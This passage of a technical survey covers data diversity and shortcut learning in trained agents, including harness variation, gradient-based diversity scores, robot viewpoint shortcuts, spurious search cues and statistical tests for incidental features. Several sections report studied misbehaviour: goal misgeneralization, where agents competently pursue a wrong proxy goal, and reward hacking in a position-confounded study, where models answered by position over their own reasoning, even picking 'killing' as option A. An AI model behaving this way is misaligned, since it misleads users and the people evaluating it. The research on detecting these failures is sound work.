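*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks fixed and varied the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The team divided the harness into five parts: the system prompt, the tool interface, the format of results, the handling of long histories and the workflow. Three versions of each part make 3⁵, or 243, possible harnesses. The team chose 18 of them so that each pair of versions from different parts appears in exactly two. This is stricter than pair coverage, which requires each pair to appear at least once.

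With the same training budget, a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on this share of workplace tasks under combinations it had not seen:

| Harnesses used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One fixed harness | 37.3% |
| 18 chosen at random | 47.9% |
| 18 balanced | 52.8% |

Training on all 243 harnesses also did worse than training on the balanced 18, even though the 243 included the ones used in the test. The full set would score 100% on any coverage measure. The worse result may be because, with a fixed budget, an agent trains on each harness far less often when there are 243 than when there are 18.

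### Spread in gradients

These experiments show what to vary, but a developer with a finished set would rather compute a score than train hundreds of agents. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, propose one called G-Vendi. It applies the Vendi Score to a description of what a model would learn from each example, in place of an embedding of what the example is about:

1. Take a problem x with a worked solution y, and a small language model.
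2. Compute the gradient of the model's loss on the solution, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter. Scale it to length 1: g = −∇ log P(y | x) / ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers by a random projection, which roughly preserves the similarity between any two gradients.
4. Compute the Vendi Score of the compressed gradients.

Training on one example lowers the loss on another roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. So a set whose gradients point in many directions should help with many kinds of problem, including ones nobody has specified.

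Jung and colleagues had a model generate 1.5 million mathematics problems and drew training sets of 10,000 to 100,000 from them, some deliberately varied and some deliberately repetitive. They trained a model on each set and tested it on seven unfamiliar benchmarks. They did the same for judging whether one sentence follows from another. These are the rank correlations between diversity and performance for mathematics, at 100,000 examples:

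| Diversity score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 |
| Entropy of the skills a language model identified | 0.81 |
| Vendi Score on embeddings | 0.75 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.75 |
| Entropy of word pairs | 0.74 |

For sentence judgments, G-Vendi had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.84 for the Vendi Score on embeddings. A diverse set of 10,000 examples often beat a less diverse set of 100,000 on unfamiliar benchmarks, although size mattered more on familiar ones.

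A further experiment shows that embedding-based diversity can be higher for the less useful training data. It compared a collection generated from 10,000 example problems and 100 personas (short descriptions of a person, used to vary the story) with one generated from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. The first has more varied reasoning, and the second has more varied subjects and phrasing. Training on 10,000 problems from the first collection led to a performance of 54.8, compared with 38.2 for the second. G-Vendi was also higher for the first collection (63.2 against 51.9), but the Vendi Score on embeddings was higher for the second (24.5 against 22.0).

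The main limitation is that all these sets came from one generator and one quality filter. Jung and colleagues warn that G-Vendi can't compare two arbitrary data sets on its own, so a developer shouldn't use it to choose between generators. This correlation, like those for Feature Activation Coverage and for the fidelity and diversity scores for text, comes from training on single texts, and it may differ for agents that take many steps. G-Vendi also probably wouldn't distinguish the two sets in INVOICE, because it needs a worked solution, and in both sets the solution is to read the description and fetch the matching file.

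### A high score with the wrong goal

An agent can fail an unfamiliar task because it lacks the skill or because it is competently pursuing a different goal. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. A success rate doesn't distinguish between these two causes of failure, and it can rise through improved skill alone.

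A constructed example based on INVOICE has two kinds of agent. One reads the description, and the other takes the newest file. Skill is the chance that an agent gets the file it is trying to get. The held-out folders come from the generator that produced set A, so the right invoice is always the newest. In real folders, the right invoice is an older one half the time.

| Agent | Skill | Success in held-out folders | Success in real folders |
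|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the description | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Takes the newest file | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Takes the newest file, after more varied training | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The agent in the last row has the best held-out score of the three. More varied training raised its success everywhere, but it also raised the share of real folders in which the agent competently delivers the wrong invoice, from 25% to 40%. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same point about planning. An agent with a better model of the world will plan more competently towards whatever goal it has, so measures that usually improve generalization can be useless or harmful if the goal is wrong.

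How much this weakens the evidence depends on who wrote the test. The four new apps in the SynthAPI test came from the same generator as the training apps, and they supply half of the score that the formula predicts. A habit shared by all these apps would not lower that half. AppWorld, the mathematics competitions and the benchmarks in *DIVE* are much better evidence because other people wrote them, so there is no particular reason for them to share the generator's habits.

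Unseen tasks can still share broad features with the training tasks. SynthAPI's instructions are never ambiguous, and its filter removes any task that a reference program can't solve. In *DIVE*, every question has an answer because the generator starts with the answer and then writes the question. A benchmark of solvable questions won't penalise an agent that has learned to answer regardless of the evidence.

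However, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that the two kinds of failure are often hard to tell apart in practice, and that a wrong goal may often make an agent fail outright. Developers are then unlikely to deploy it. Good results on tests from many sources rule out the cruder proxy goals, including "take the newest file" if enough of the tests require an older file. AppWorld also fails an agent that makes unintended changes, which catches some goals that a check of the final answer would miss. Proxy goals survive when few or no test tasks distinguish them from the intended goal, and a higher average score gives no information about them. He and colleagues warn that two agents with similar success rates may differ in safety and in how severe their failures are.

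A developer who allocated a budget by the table of exponents could even miss the right fix. In INVOICE, that fix is to redate 200 folders, which changes only content, the least valuable kind of variation in the table. The developer would create new worlds instead.

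## Does more diversity stop agents from learning shortcuts?

It depends on what the added variety changes. Several teams trained agents on data in which an incidental feature, such as the camera angle, predicted the right action. They then tested the agents where that feature pointed to the wrong action, so an agent that relied on it would make mistakes. More variety removed the shortcut in some of these experiments but created it in one.

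### Robots that reach for the wrong object

Open X-Embodiment is a collection of over a million recordings of robots at work. Different groups collected its sub-datasets independently, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to test three robot models trained on this collection. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three kept picking up a can of Coke instead. The two tasks come from different sub-datasets, so the models had apparently learned to do whatever robots usually did in a scene that looked like this one.

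The team measured the visual diversity of each sub-dataset with the score

diversity = 1 / E[ exp(−t ‖a − b‖²) ]

Here a and b are embeddings, scaled to length 1, of the opening images of two randomly chosen recordings, and E is the average over such pairs. The constant t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. At t = 20, a sub-dataset of identical images scores 1, and one with n equally common images that look nothing alike scores about n. Disparity uses the same formula, except that a and b come from different sub-datasets and the average is over all pairs of sub-datasets.

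The 27 sub-datasets were far less diverse than standard image collections. Even DROID, a recent sub-dataset designed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower than those collections. The sub-datasets also had very little in common, with only 165 of 182,158 tasks appearing in more than one.

### One bit that diversity doesn't remove

Xing and colleagues use mutual information to explain why this structure encourages shortcuts. Let T be the task and V the camera viewpoint. They divide the mutual information by the average entropy of the two features:

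normalized mutual information = 2 I(T, V) / ( H(T) + H(V) )

Entropy, H, is the number of bits needed to specify a feature's value. The normalized score is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Suppose the data consists of two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks or viewpoints, and tasks and viewpoints vary independently within each one.

1. The viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset a recording comes from and nothing more about the task. With two equal sub-datasets, that is exactly 1 bit, so I(T, V) = 1.
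2. The entropy of T is 1 bit for the choice of sub-dataset, plus the average entropy of the tasks within a sub-dataset. The same holds for V.
3. Let C be the sum of four entropies, those of the tasks and of the viewpoints within each sub-dataset. Then H(T) + H(V) = 2 + C/2.
4. The normalized mutual information is therefore 2 / (2 + C/2), or 4 / (C + 4).

The table shows this for C = 0, 4 and 16 bits, with two different sets for C = 16. The last column gives the best success rate for an agent that sees the viewpoint and ignores the instruction.

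| In each sub-dataset | C | Mutual information | Normalized | Success from viewpoint alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1 viewpoint | 0 | 1 bit | 1 | 100% |
| 2 tasks, 2 viewpoints | 4 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 50% |
| 16 tasks, 16 viewpoints | 16 | 1 bit | 0.2 | 6% |
| 1 task, 256 viewpoints | 16 | 1 bit | 0.2 | 100% |

Xing and colleagues conclude that low diversity strengthens the spurious correlation, but the mutual information is 1 bit in every row. The normalized score falls only because the denominator grows. Adding tasks does make the viewpoint less useful for choosing the right action, because 1 bit is then a smaller part of what the agent needs to know. Adding viewpoints doesn't, but it lowers the score just as much. A normalized score of 0.2 can therefore describe a set where the viewpoint alone is nearly useless or one where it is all the agent needs.

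Even with 16 tasks in each sub-dataset, an agent could still learn a shortcut, using the viewpoint to choose a group of 16 tasks and the instruction to choose a task within that group. This rule earns full reward in training, so its distinguishing share α is 0, but it fails whenever a task appears from the other group's viewpoint. The formula can't establish that diversity removes the shortcut, so the case for diversity needs experimental evidence.

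The paper also gives an upper limit on the normalized mutual information based on overlap. This limit falls to 0 when the two sub-datasets contain all the same tasks and viewpoints. That is correct if each task and viewpoint is equally common in both, but not in general. Suppose both sub-datasets contain the same two tasks and the same two viewpoints. One uses the first task 90% of the time and the first viewpoint 90% of the time, and the other uses each of them 10% of the time. The stated limit is 0, but the normalized mutual information is 0.32, and the viewpoint still predicts the task in 82% of recordings. As with pair coverage, it matters how often each combination occurs.

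### Ten viewpoints did worse than two

For their main experiments, Xing and colleagues used a simulated robot arm that picks up a bowl and puts it on a plate. The bowl starts in one of ten places, and the instruction names the place. They split the training data into two groups, each with its own starting places and range of camera viewpoints. In the test, the robot saw each group's tasks from the other group's viewpoints.

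They measured how often the robot succeeded and how much it relied on the shortcut. For the second measure, people watched each recording and scored it 1 if the robot clearly did the task associated with the viewpoint, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even if it failed.

The team tested three models: a vision-only model called Diffusion Policy, a small language-conditioned model called MiniVLA, and π0, which was pretrained on large robot datasets. Widening the range of viewpoints within each group and moving the two ranges closer together each reduced reliance on the shortcut in all three models. The robots went from never succeeding on the swapped tasks to sometimes succeeding. Learning to do the tasks properly took more variety than weakening the shortcut did. Increasing the number of starting places per group from one to five also helped,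 except in the vision-only model, which had no instruction it could follow instead of the viewpoint.

Two details make it harder to attribute the result to diversity alone. The centres of the viewpoint ranges stayed fixed, so widening the ranges also narrowed the gap between them. The team also used 200 demonstrations per task, so a group with five starting places had five times as many demonstrations as a group with one.

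In a further experiment, the team increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own viewpoint, and MiniVLA's success on new combinations dropped to zero. With two viewpoints, each shared by five tasks, the mutual information between viewpoint and task is 1 bit and the normalized value is 0.46. With ten, the mutual information rises to log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and the normalized value rises to 1. The viewpoint then identifies the exact task, so the robot does not need the instruction.

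This change would have counted as an improvement under a diversity score. If viewpoints were the only visual difference and were far apart, the team's own score would rise from 1 to 5 within each group. Coverage of viewpoints would also rise.

### A bridge between two cameras

The team repeated the test with a real robot arm and two cameras. In the training data for π0, the instruction to put a tissue bag on a plate always came with the left camera, and the instruction for a snack bag always came with the right. Both bags were on the table in every demonstration, so only the instruction and the camera indicated which one to pick up. When the team swapped the cameras, the robot usually picked up the bag that had gone with that camera in training instead of the one in the instruction.

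They then tried two remedies. One was to add demonstrations with a third object, recorded by both cameras. The other was to use an image model to generate a version of each training image from the other camera's position.

| Training data for π0 | Degree of shortcut use | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| With a third object under both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
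| With generated images from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

These figures are rough because they come from ten trials per condition, but the third object had a large effect. Xing and colleagues call this object a "bridge" because it connects the two halves of the data. None of the added demonstrations showed the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. The robot could therefore have matched every demonstration by learning to fetch the third object on request and otherwise choose between the bags by camera angle. Instead, it followed the instruction for all three objects, perhaps because a single rule is easier to learn than a rule with an exception.

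*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a case in which rebalancing existing data helped. A robot had to pull books from a shelf either horizontally or vertically. The demonstrations included equal numbers of both motions, but each motion appeared more often with one background colour. A method called Cupid identified the demonstrations responsible for failures, mainly horizontal pulls against a white background. After the data was rebalanced, the robot succeeded in 84% of tests against white.

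### The same data, different models

Xing and colleagues suggest that a model tends to rely on whichever feature differs most between sub-datasets. They show this for a linear model whose weights all start at zero. The first update to each weight is proportional to the covariance between its feature and the correct output. If the two groups' viewpoints lie three times as far apart, that covariance is about three times as large, and the model learns to use the viewpoint sooner. In Open X-Embodiment, the images differ more between sub-datasets than the instructions do, which may be why the models followed the scene. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) makes the related point that a model may rely on an incidental feature because it is easier to learn, even if the relevant feature predicts the right action better.

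The model also affects what is easy to learn. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata et al., 2026) reproduced the viewpoint shortcut with two bowl tasks and a wider range of models. SmolVLA, one of the smaller models, showed no shortcut. Replacing the part of SmolVLA that processes images and language generally made it perform worse. The version whose component scored highest on general benchmarks often used the shortcut and rarely succeeded.

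They also blocked the model's access to the image or the instruction at one layer at a time. In the early layers, visual information pushed the planned action towards the task associated with the viewpoint. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to correct this. In the models prone to the shortcut, the correction was weak or went in the wrong direction.

Changing the training method can also help. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains a model to predict how the task will unfold, in a form that leaves out viewpoint and background. On Xing and colleagues' swapped-viewpoint test, this model reached 58% success and a shortcut score of 0.05, while an ordinary model never succeeded and had a shortcut score of 0.73. The new model also learned from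 recordings with altered viewpoints and backgrounds, so some of the improvement may come from more varied data.

### Testing a cue by adding and removing it

The robots above learned by imitation, but reinforcement learning can produce shortcuts too. Yang and colleagues, whose agents searched the web when they saw a meaningless tag, used a paired test to measure this. They gave the agent each mathematics problem twice, once with the cue and once without it, and computed

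Δ = search rate with the cue − search rate without it

Both versions contain the same problem, so its difficulty can't explain the difference. The cue itself might suggest searching, so the team also ran the test on the original model and on agents trained without the cue. Neither showed an increase of more than 2 percentage points.

They tried three cues, each in a separate training run. The cue appeared on every factual question and on no mathematics problem. The table gives Δ in percentage points for mathematics problems from DeepMath, which also supplied the training problems, and from GSM8K, which did not.

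| Cue on factual questions | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| A label resembling a web-index entry | +19.9 | +39.2 |
| A tag reading "reference" | +7.7 | +20.1 |
| An instruction to put the answer between tags | +21.7 | +9.5 |

The instruction about answer tags is the most realistic of the three, because generated tasks often end with a stock sentence about the output format. It was also the only cue that clearly reduced accuracy on GSM8K, from 93.4% to 81.6%. The agent searched on fewer than 10% of those problems, so needless searches probably don't explain the whole drop.

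The effect appeared only for web search, which the agents had learned to use well. They had not learned to use Python well, and putting the search-like cues on the mathematics problems instead didn't make them use it needlessly on factual questions. Yang and colleagues infer that better agents may be more prone to this kind of shortcut, but the evidence is limited because they compared only two tools. They could have tested this further by training the agents until they were also good at mathematics and checking whether a Python shortcut appeared.

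They also weakened the link between the cue and the type of question, using the instruction about answer tags. The first column shows what percentage of the training questions with the cue called for search.

| Questions with the cue that called for search | Δ on DeepMath | Δ on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
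| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The shortcut disappeared between 80% and 70%, well before the cue and the question type became independent. If half of all questions had the cue in every run, the mutual information between cue and question type was 0.28 bits at 80% and 0.12 bits at 70%. The team trained a single 7-billion-parameter model, with one run per setting, so the threshold may differ elsewhere. Still, one exception in ten was too few to prevent the shortcut here, whereas an α of about 10% was enough for the agents that navigated mazes. The difference may be because a needless search reduces the agent's reward only slightly or not at all.

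### Charging for needless searches

Yang and colleagues' remedy changes the reward and leaves the tasks alone. A second language model looks at each tool call and judges whether a competent model would need that tool to answer the question. Each unnecessary call costs half a point:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct, else 0, minus 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

A correct answer with one needless search therefore earns 0.5. Some factual questions don't require a search, so an agent that searches whenever it sees the cue now loses reward even on the original training questions. In effect, the new reward turns those questions into distinguishing tasks.

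With this reward, Δ was at most 0.3 points for all three cues. Accuracy on mathematics stayed at about the level of agents trained without a cue, or rose slightly. But these agents almost never searched on mathematics problems, with or without the cue, and the team reports their accuracy only on mathematics, so it is unclear whether they still searched when a factual question required it. The remedy also works only for behaviour the judge can recognise as unnecessary. In INVOICE, a judge that checked tool calls one at a time would not object to opening the newest file, because that file is the right one in every task of set A.

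### When the right answer is always A

Varied questions don't prevent a shortcut if one feature stays constant throughout. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions with four options. In one version of the training set the right answer was always option A, and in the other its position varied. Both versions used the same problems and options, and every reward was correct. Like sets A and B of INVOICE, they differ in only one detail.

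The researchers trained ten models by reinforcement learning and tested them on 135 new problems with the answer positions shuffled. A version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 67% after training on varied positions, but only 26% after training on the set with every answer at A, when it chose A 99% of the time. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, dropped from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen models trained on the same all-A set kept solving the problems and rarely chose A by default.

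Size alone doesn't explain this, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted the shortcut while the Llama model of similar size did not. One possible reason is that a model that already solves a problem on every attempt gets the same reward each time, so the advantages are 0 and the update doesn't push it towards A. The first stage of training may also have favoured the shortcut, because it rewarded the models for giving a letter with no reasoning.

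Some models solved the problem correctly but then gave a different answer. In one example, a model calculated that one drink costs $2 more than another, which was option D, but answered A. Another language model judged that Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters made this kind of error on 66% of the test problems. The maximum is about 75%, which a model would reach by solving every problem and always answering A. A stricter check, based only on the last number in the reasoning, found a mismatch on 19%. Based on accuracy alone, it would have seemed that these models had become bad at mathematics.

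The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions in areas such as biology and management, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training on varied positions. The researchers also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B. This test used a single prompt, but swapping the options showed that the model was choosing by position rather than content.

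Adding variety afterwards only partly removed the shortcut. The researchers trained the affected models for 200 more updates with shuffled positions, and some recovered almost completely. But two of the three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A on about 84% of the questions about other subjects, and the model still chose killing in 70% of samples when it was option A. A developer who finds a shortcut late may therefore need to retrain from an earlier checkpoint instead of adding corrected tasks.

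### How earlier goals shape later ones

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* examines more systematically which features an agent learns to pursue. The agents moved through small mazes and earned a reward for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

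The agents' choices were consistent. For each agent, the researchers used some of the pairs to give every object a single score. These scores predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs that had a clear preference. Of all the colours and shapes, the cross had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black.

They also built a simple model of how these preferences form. It estimates a similarity s for every pair of features, and the similarity of two objects is the sum over all pairings of their features. If the agent starts with no preferences and training on a goal runs to completion, then

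value of another object / value of the goal = s(other object, goal) / s(goal, goal)

With the fitted similarities, after training on a red cross, a blue cross has 63% of the goal's value and a red ring has 25%, so the agent mostly pursues crosses. After training on a red diamond, a blue diamond has 42% and a red ring has 47%, so colour matters slightly more. Whether the agent learns colour or shape therefore depends on the particular colour and shape the designer chose.

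Earlier training can also block later learning. An agent that first learned to reach red diamonds and then trained on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Pursuing red already earned the reward in the second stage, so the agent had little need to learn the new shape. A shortcut could also persist if it still works on most of the tasks a developer adds later. Agents trained on more features pursued more kinds of objects in the tests, so more variety in the rewarded objects had made them less selective without teaching them which feature mattered.

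These agents were small image-processing networks, with one run per training sequence, and the strong effect of shape is typical of such networks. Language models can depend even more sharply on earlier training. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same questions under two labels. Rewarding correct answers under one label reduced accuracy under the other from 40% to zero. The team had deliberately taught the model two patterns of behaviour beforehand, each of which included refusing to answer under one label, so the result shows only that such a failure is possible.

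### Three ways to add variety

The experiments suggest that variety helps when it breaks the link between an incidental feature and the right action. TWO-BY-TWO shows how different kinds of variety compare. In its matched set, library tasks always need the database and clinic tasks always need email. A developer could make the set more varied in three ways:

- **More industries.** Use ten industries, each with its own tool.
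- **A bridge.** Add file editing to both industries, so that a third of each industry's tasks need it.
- **Crossing.** Change the tool in 200 of the 1,000 tasks, so that 100 library tasks need email and 100 clinic tasks need the database.

The table gives α for two shortcuts. One always picks the tool by industry, using the database for libraries and email for clinics. The other edits a file if the user asks for that, and otherwise picks the tool by industry.

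| Set | Mutual information | α, industry only | α, industry unless asked to edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| More industries | 3.32 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge | 0.67 bits | 33% | 0 |
| Crossing | 0.28 bits | 20% | 20% |

Using ten industries would improve most diversity scores and probably raise success on unfamiliar tasks. But it would also make the industry an even better predictor of the tool, as the ten viewpoints did for the robot. The bridge penalises the simple shortcut but not the one with an exception. The real robot didn't learn the second shortcut, but another model might. Crossing penalises both shortcuts without adding an industry or tool. With the same amount of crossing, though, Yang and colleagues' agents still searched when they saw the cue, so a developer would do better to make the tool fully independent of the industry.

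## How can shared incidental features be found directly?

Crossing a feature with the right action works only if the developer knows which feature to cross. Yang and colleagues planted their cues themselves, and Xing and colleagues already suspected the camera. A developer with 1,000 generated tasks does not start with that knowledge. Most methods for finding unknown features come from research on text classifiers, whose builders have long had the same problem with data written by people.

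### Testing one word at a time

The simplest search goes through every word in the data and checks whether it predicts the right answer. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a statistical test for this. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature, taken alone, carries any information about the answer. With two equally common answers, each should be right in half of the tasks that contain the word "urgent", in half of those that contain "folder", and so on for every word. The test measures how far a word departs from this:

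z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of tasks that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those tasks with a given answer, and p₀ is the share expected by chance. The result is the number of standard deviations between p̂ and p₀.

Suppose 200 tasks contain "urgent", 140 of them have the same answer, and the rate expected by chance, p₀, is 0.5. Then p̂ is 0.7, the standard deviation is √(0.25/200), or about 0.035, and z is about 5.7. A word unrelated to the answer would score that high about once in 130 million tries. But if 60% of all tasks have that answer, p₀ should be 0.6, and the same 140 tasks give a z of only 2.9.

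The value of z also depends on the number of tasks. A word with the same answer in 14 of 20 tasks also has a share of 70%, but its z is 1.8. Earlier searches ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which depends only on the share when the answers are equally common. They needed arbitrary cut-offs to exclude rare words, and they missed common words that appear only slightly more often with one answer.

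Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words for association with the labels in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Because so many tests would produce false alarms, they used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate (here 1%) by the number of tests. A word then needed a z-score of about 5.0 to count as significant, and a very large number of words still exceeded that threshold. The words with the highest scores for "neither" were "for" and "to", which few people would have thought to check.

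They also tested a model trained on SNLI with single-word inputs. The model's probability for the associated answer was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z than for the 50 with the lowest. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect within full sentences may differ.

Larger sets show more of these correlations. To explain why, Gardner and colleagues imagine a writer who starts from unbiased examples but discards a fraction r of those in which a feature comes with the answer the writer doesn't expect. Among the remaining examples with the feature, the share with the expected answer rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r). Discarding one in ten gives 52.6%. Among 200 tasks with the feature, z is then about 0.7, too small to notice, but among 20,000 it is 7.4. Generating more tasks in the same way therefore makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't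 reduce it. Using several writers helps if their biases are unrelated, but not if they all have the same instructions or habits. The similarity between different models' answers suggests that generators often do share habits.

### Is every correlation a warning?

Gardner and colleagues assume that in a language task, every correlation between a single feature and the answer is spurious. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually appears in positive reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. A system that relies on the word alone has learned reviewers' writing habits, which may change.

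Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats different kinds of correlation alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive review, because most reviewers like pizza, and the two words could have the same z. But replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses the verdict, while replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves it unchanged. Reviewers could also plausibly dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any using "amazing" as an insult.

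A word can also have a z of 0 and still strongly affect the answer. Suppose each review says that a dish "was great", "wasn't great", "was disappointing" or "wasn't disappointing", and that half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones use "wasn't". Then "great" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, yet swapping it for "disappointing" always reverses the verdict. This balance depends on exact proportions, so in ordinary text nearly every word will correlate with the answer to some degree. Eisenstein concludes that separating the harmful correlations from the rest requires knowledge of the task.

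Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show that removing all single-word correlations wouldn't be enough anyway. Their toy training set has four reviews:

| Review | Verdict |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each verdict, so every single-word correlation is 0. A model can still classify every example correctly by memorising word pairs, but it will then misread "not very good" because it contains "very good". One could also balance the pairs, and then the triples, but a model can learn nothing from a set in which every combination is balanced. Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some correlations are useful knowledge. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a model should be able to assume this when the text leaves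 it out.

*Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. It looks for similar clues in benchmarks by training a simple classifier to predict the answers from single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Using pairs lets the classifier detect combinations that a test of one word at a time would miss. Such a classifier would get all four toy reviews right, which would show that the set has a shortcut even though every word passes the z-test.

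Given these objections, a high z is only a reason to examine a word. The assumption is also less natural for agent tasks than for language understanding. If a request contains the word "email", the agent should usually send an email, so a developer who balanced the data until that word no longer predicted the tool would train the agent to ignore what the user asked for.

### The rewarded action in place of a label

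A generated agent task has no label such as "positive", but the developer can instead use any aspect of the rewarded behaviour that takes a few values, such as which tool the reference solution calls first, whether it changes any records, or whether the right answer is in the last row. Yang and colleagues' formal definition uses a tool in place of the label. An agent has learned a spurious cue if the cue makes it much more likely to call a tool that gives no advantage on the task.

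Their training sets would have failed the z-test by a wide margin. The cue appeared on all 500 factual questions and no others, so with chance at 0.5, the z for calling web search is √500, or about 22. But the code-like cues would have had the same z for calling Python, and they produced no shortcut. The shortcut was also absent in the run where 70% of the questions with the cue needed search, the same share as for "urgent" above. A high z therefore doesn't show that the agent has learned a shortcut, and the agent still has to be tested.

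A different check hides the part of the task that ought to determine the answer. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* describes earlier work in which a model beat chance on prompts that no longer contained the information needed to answer. In TWO-BY-TWO, a developer could hide the user's request and train a small model to predict the tool from the rest of the task. The model would be right every time in the matched set and half the time in the crossed set. In INVOICE, the developer could hide the description and train a model to pick the right invoice from the folder alone. If each folder holds 20 invoices, the model should be right 5% of the time, because only the description should identify the right invoice. In set A, it could be right 100% of the time by learning to pick the newest invoice.

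Unlike counting, this method works even if nobody has thought of the newest-file rule. But the model must be able to compare dates, which a classifier based on word counts can't do. A success rate above chance shows only that something in the folder reveals the answer, so the developer still has to find out what it is.

Once the developer has found a feature, they can edit the tasks to address it, but the result depends on how the edits change the right answers. Under strong assumptions, Gardner and colleagues prove that a set of edited examples is free of single-feature correlations only if the edits reverse the answer about half the time (unless the original data was already unbiased or the edits change every feature). They compared two existing collections of edited examples. In a collection of yes-or-no questions, a typical word came with a reversed answer 43% of the time, and nearly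 all the correlations disappeared. In a collection of film reviews, the edits always reversed the verdict, and the correlations looked much the same as before. TWO-BY-TWO shows why, since changing the tool in every task of the matched set would pair libraries with email and clinics with the database, which is just as easy to exploit. Changing it in half of each industry's tasks produces the crossed set.

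### Searching for pairs of concepts

Many incidental features are hard to find by searching for particular words. For example, a generator might always write impatient customers into its refund tasks without using any one word for impatience. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) search for concepts instead of words. They describe each text by the features of a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network behind Feature Activation Coverage. Theirs has 61,521 features with a short written label, such as "mentions of dogs". A feature counts as present if it is active anywhere in the text, so they can check for all of them by running the text through a language model once.

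The search then looks for features that occur together more often than chance would produce. It uses normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = log [ p(i, j) / ( p(i) p(j) ) ] / ( −log p(i, j) )

Here p(i) is the share of texts with feature i, and p(i, j) is the share with both i and j. The value is 1 if the two features occur only together, 0 if they are independent, and −1 if they never occur together.

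In the matched set of TWO-BY-TWO, "library" and "database" each occur in half the tasks, and always together. The fraction inside the logarithm is 0.5 / 0.25, or 2, so the numerator is 1 in base 2. The denominator is also 1, so the NPMI is 1. In the crossed set, the two features occur together in a quarter of the tasks, so the fraction is 1 and the NPMI is 0. The table also includes the set from the previous section in which the developer changed the tool in 200 of the 1,000 tasks.

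| Set | Library tasks that need the database | z | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 500 of 500 | 22.4 | 1 |
| 200 tasks changed | 400 of 500 | 13.4 | 0.51 |
| Crossed | 250 of 500 | 0 | 0 |

On real data, Jiang and colleagues looked at pairs with an NPMI above 0.6. The set in the middle row would fall below that cut-off, but Yang and colleagues' agents still learned a shortcut when 80% of the questions with the cue called for search. A developer looking for shortcuts would need a lower cut-off and would have more pairs to read.

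NPMI also treats rare features differently from the z-test. Two features that occur only in the same 10 tasks out of 1,000 have an NPMI of 1, the same as two that occur only in the same 500. The largest possible z for a feature in 10 tasks is √10, or about 3.2, which is too low to pass when thousands of features are tested. So NPMI is better at finding small clusters, but it also gives a value of 1 to two features that each occur in only one task and share it by chance.

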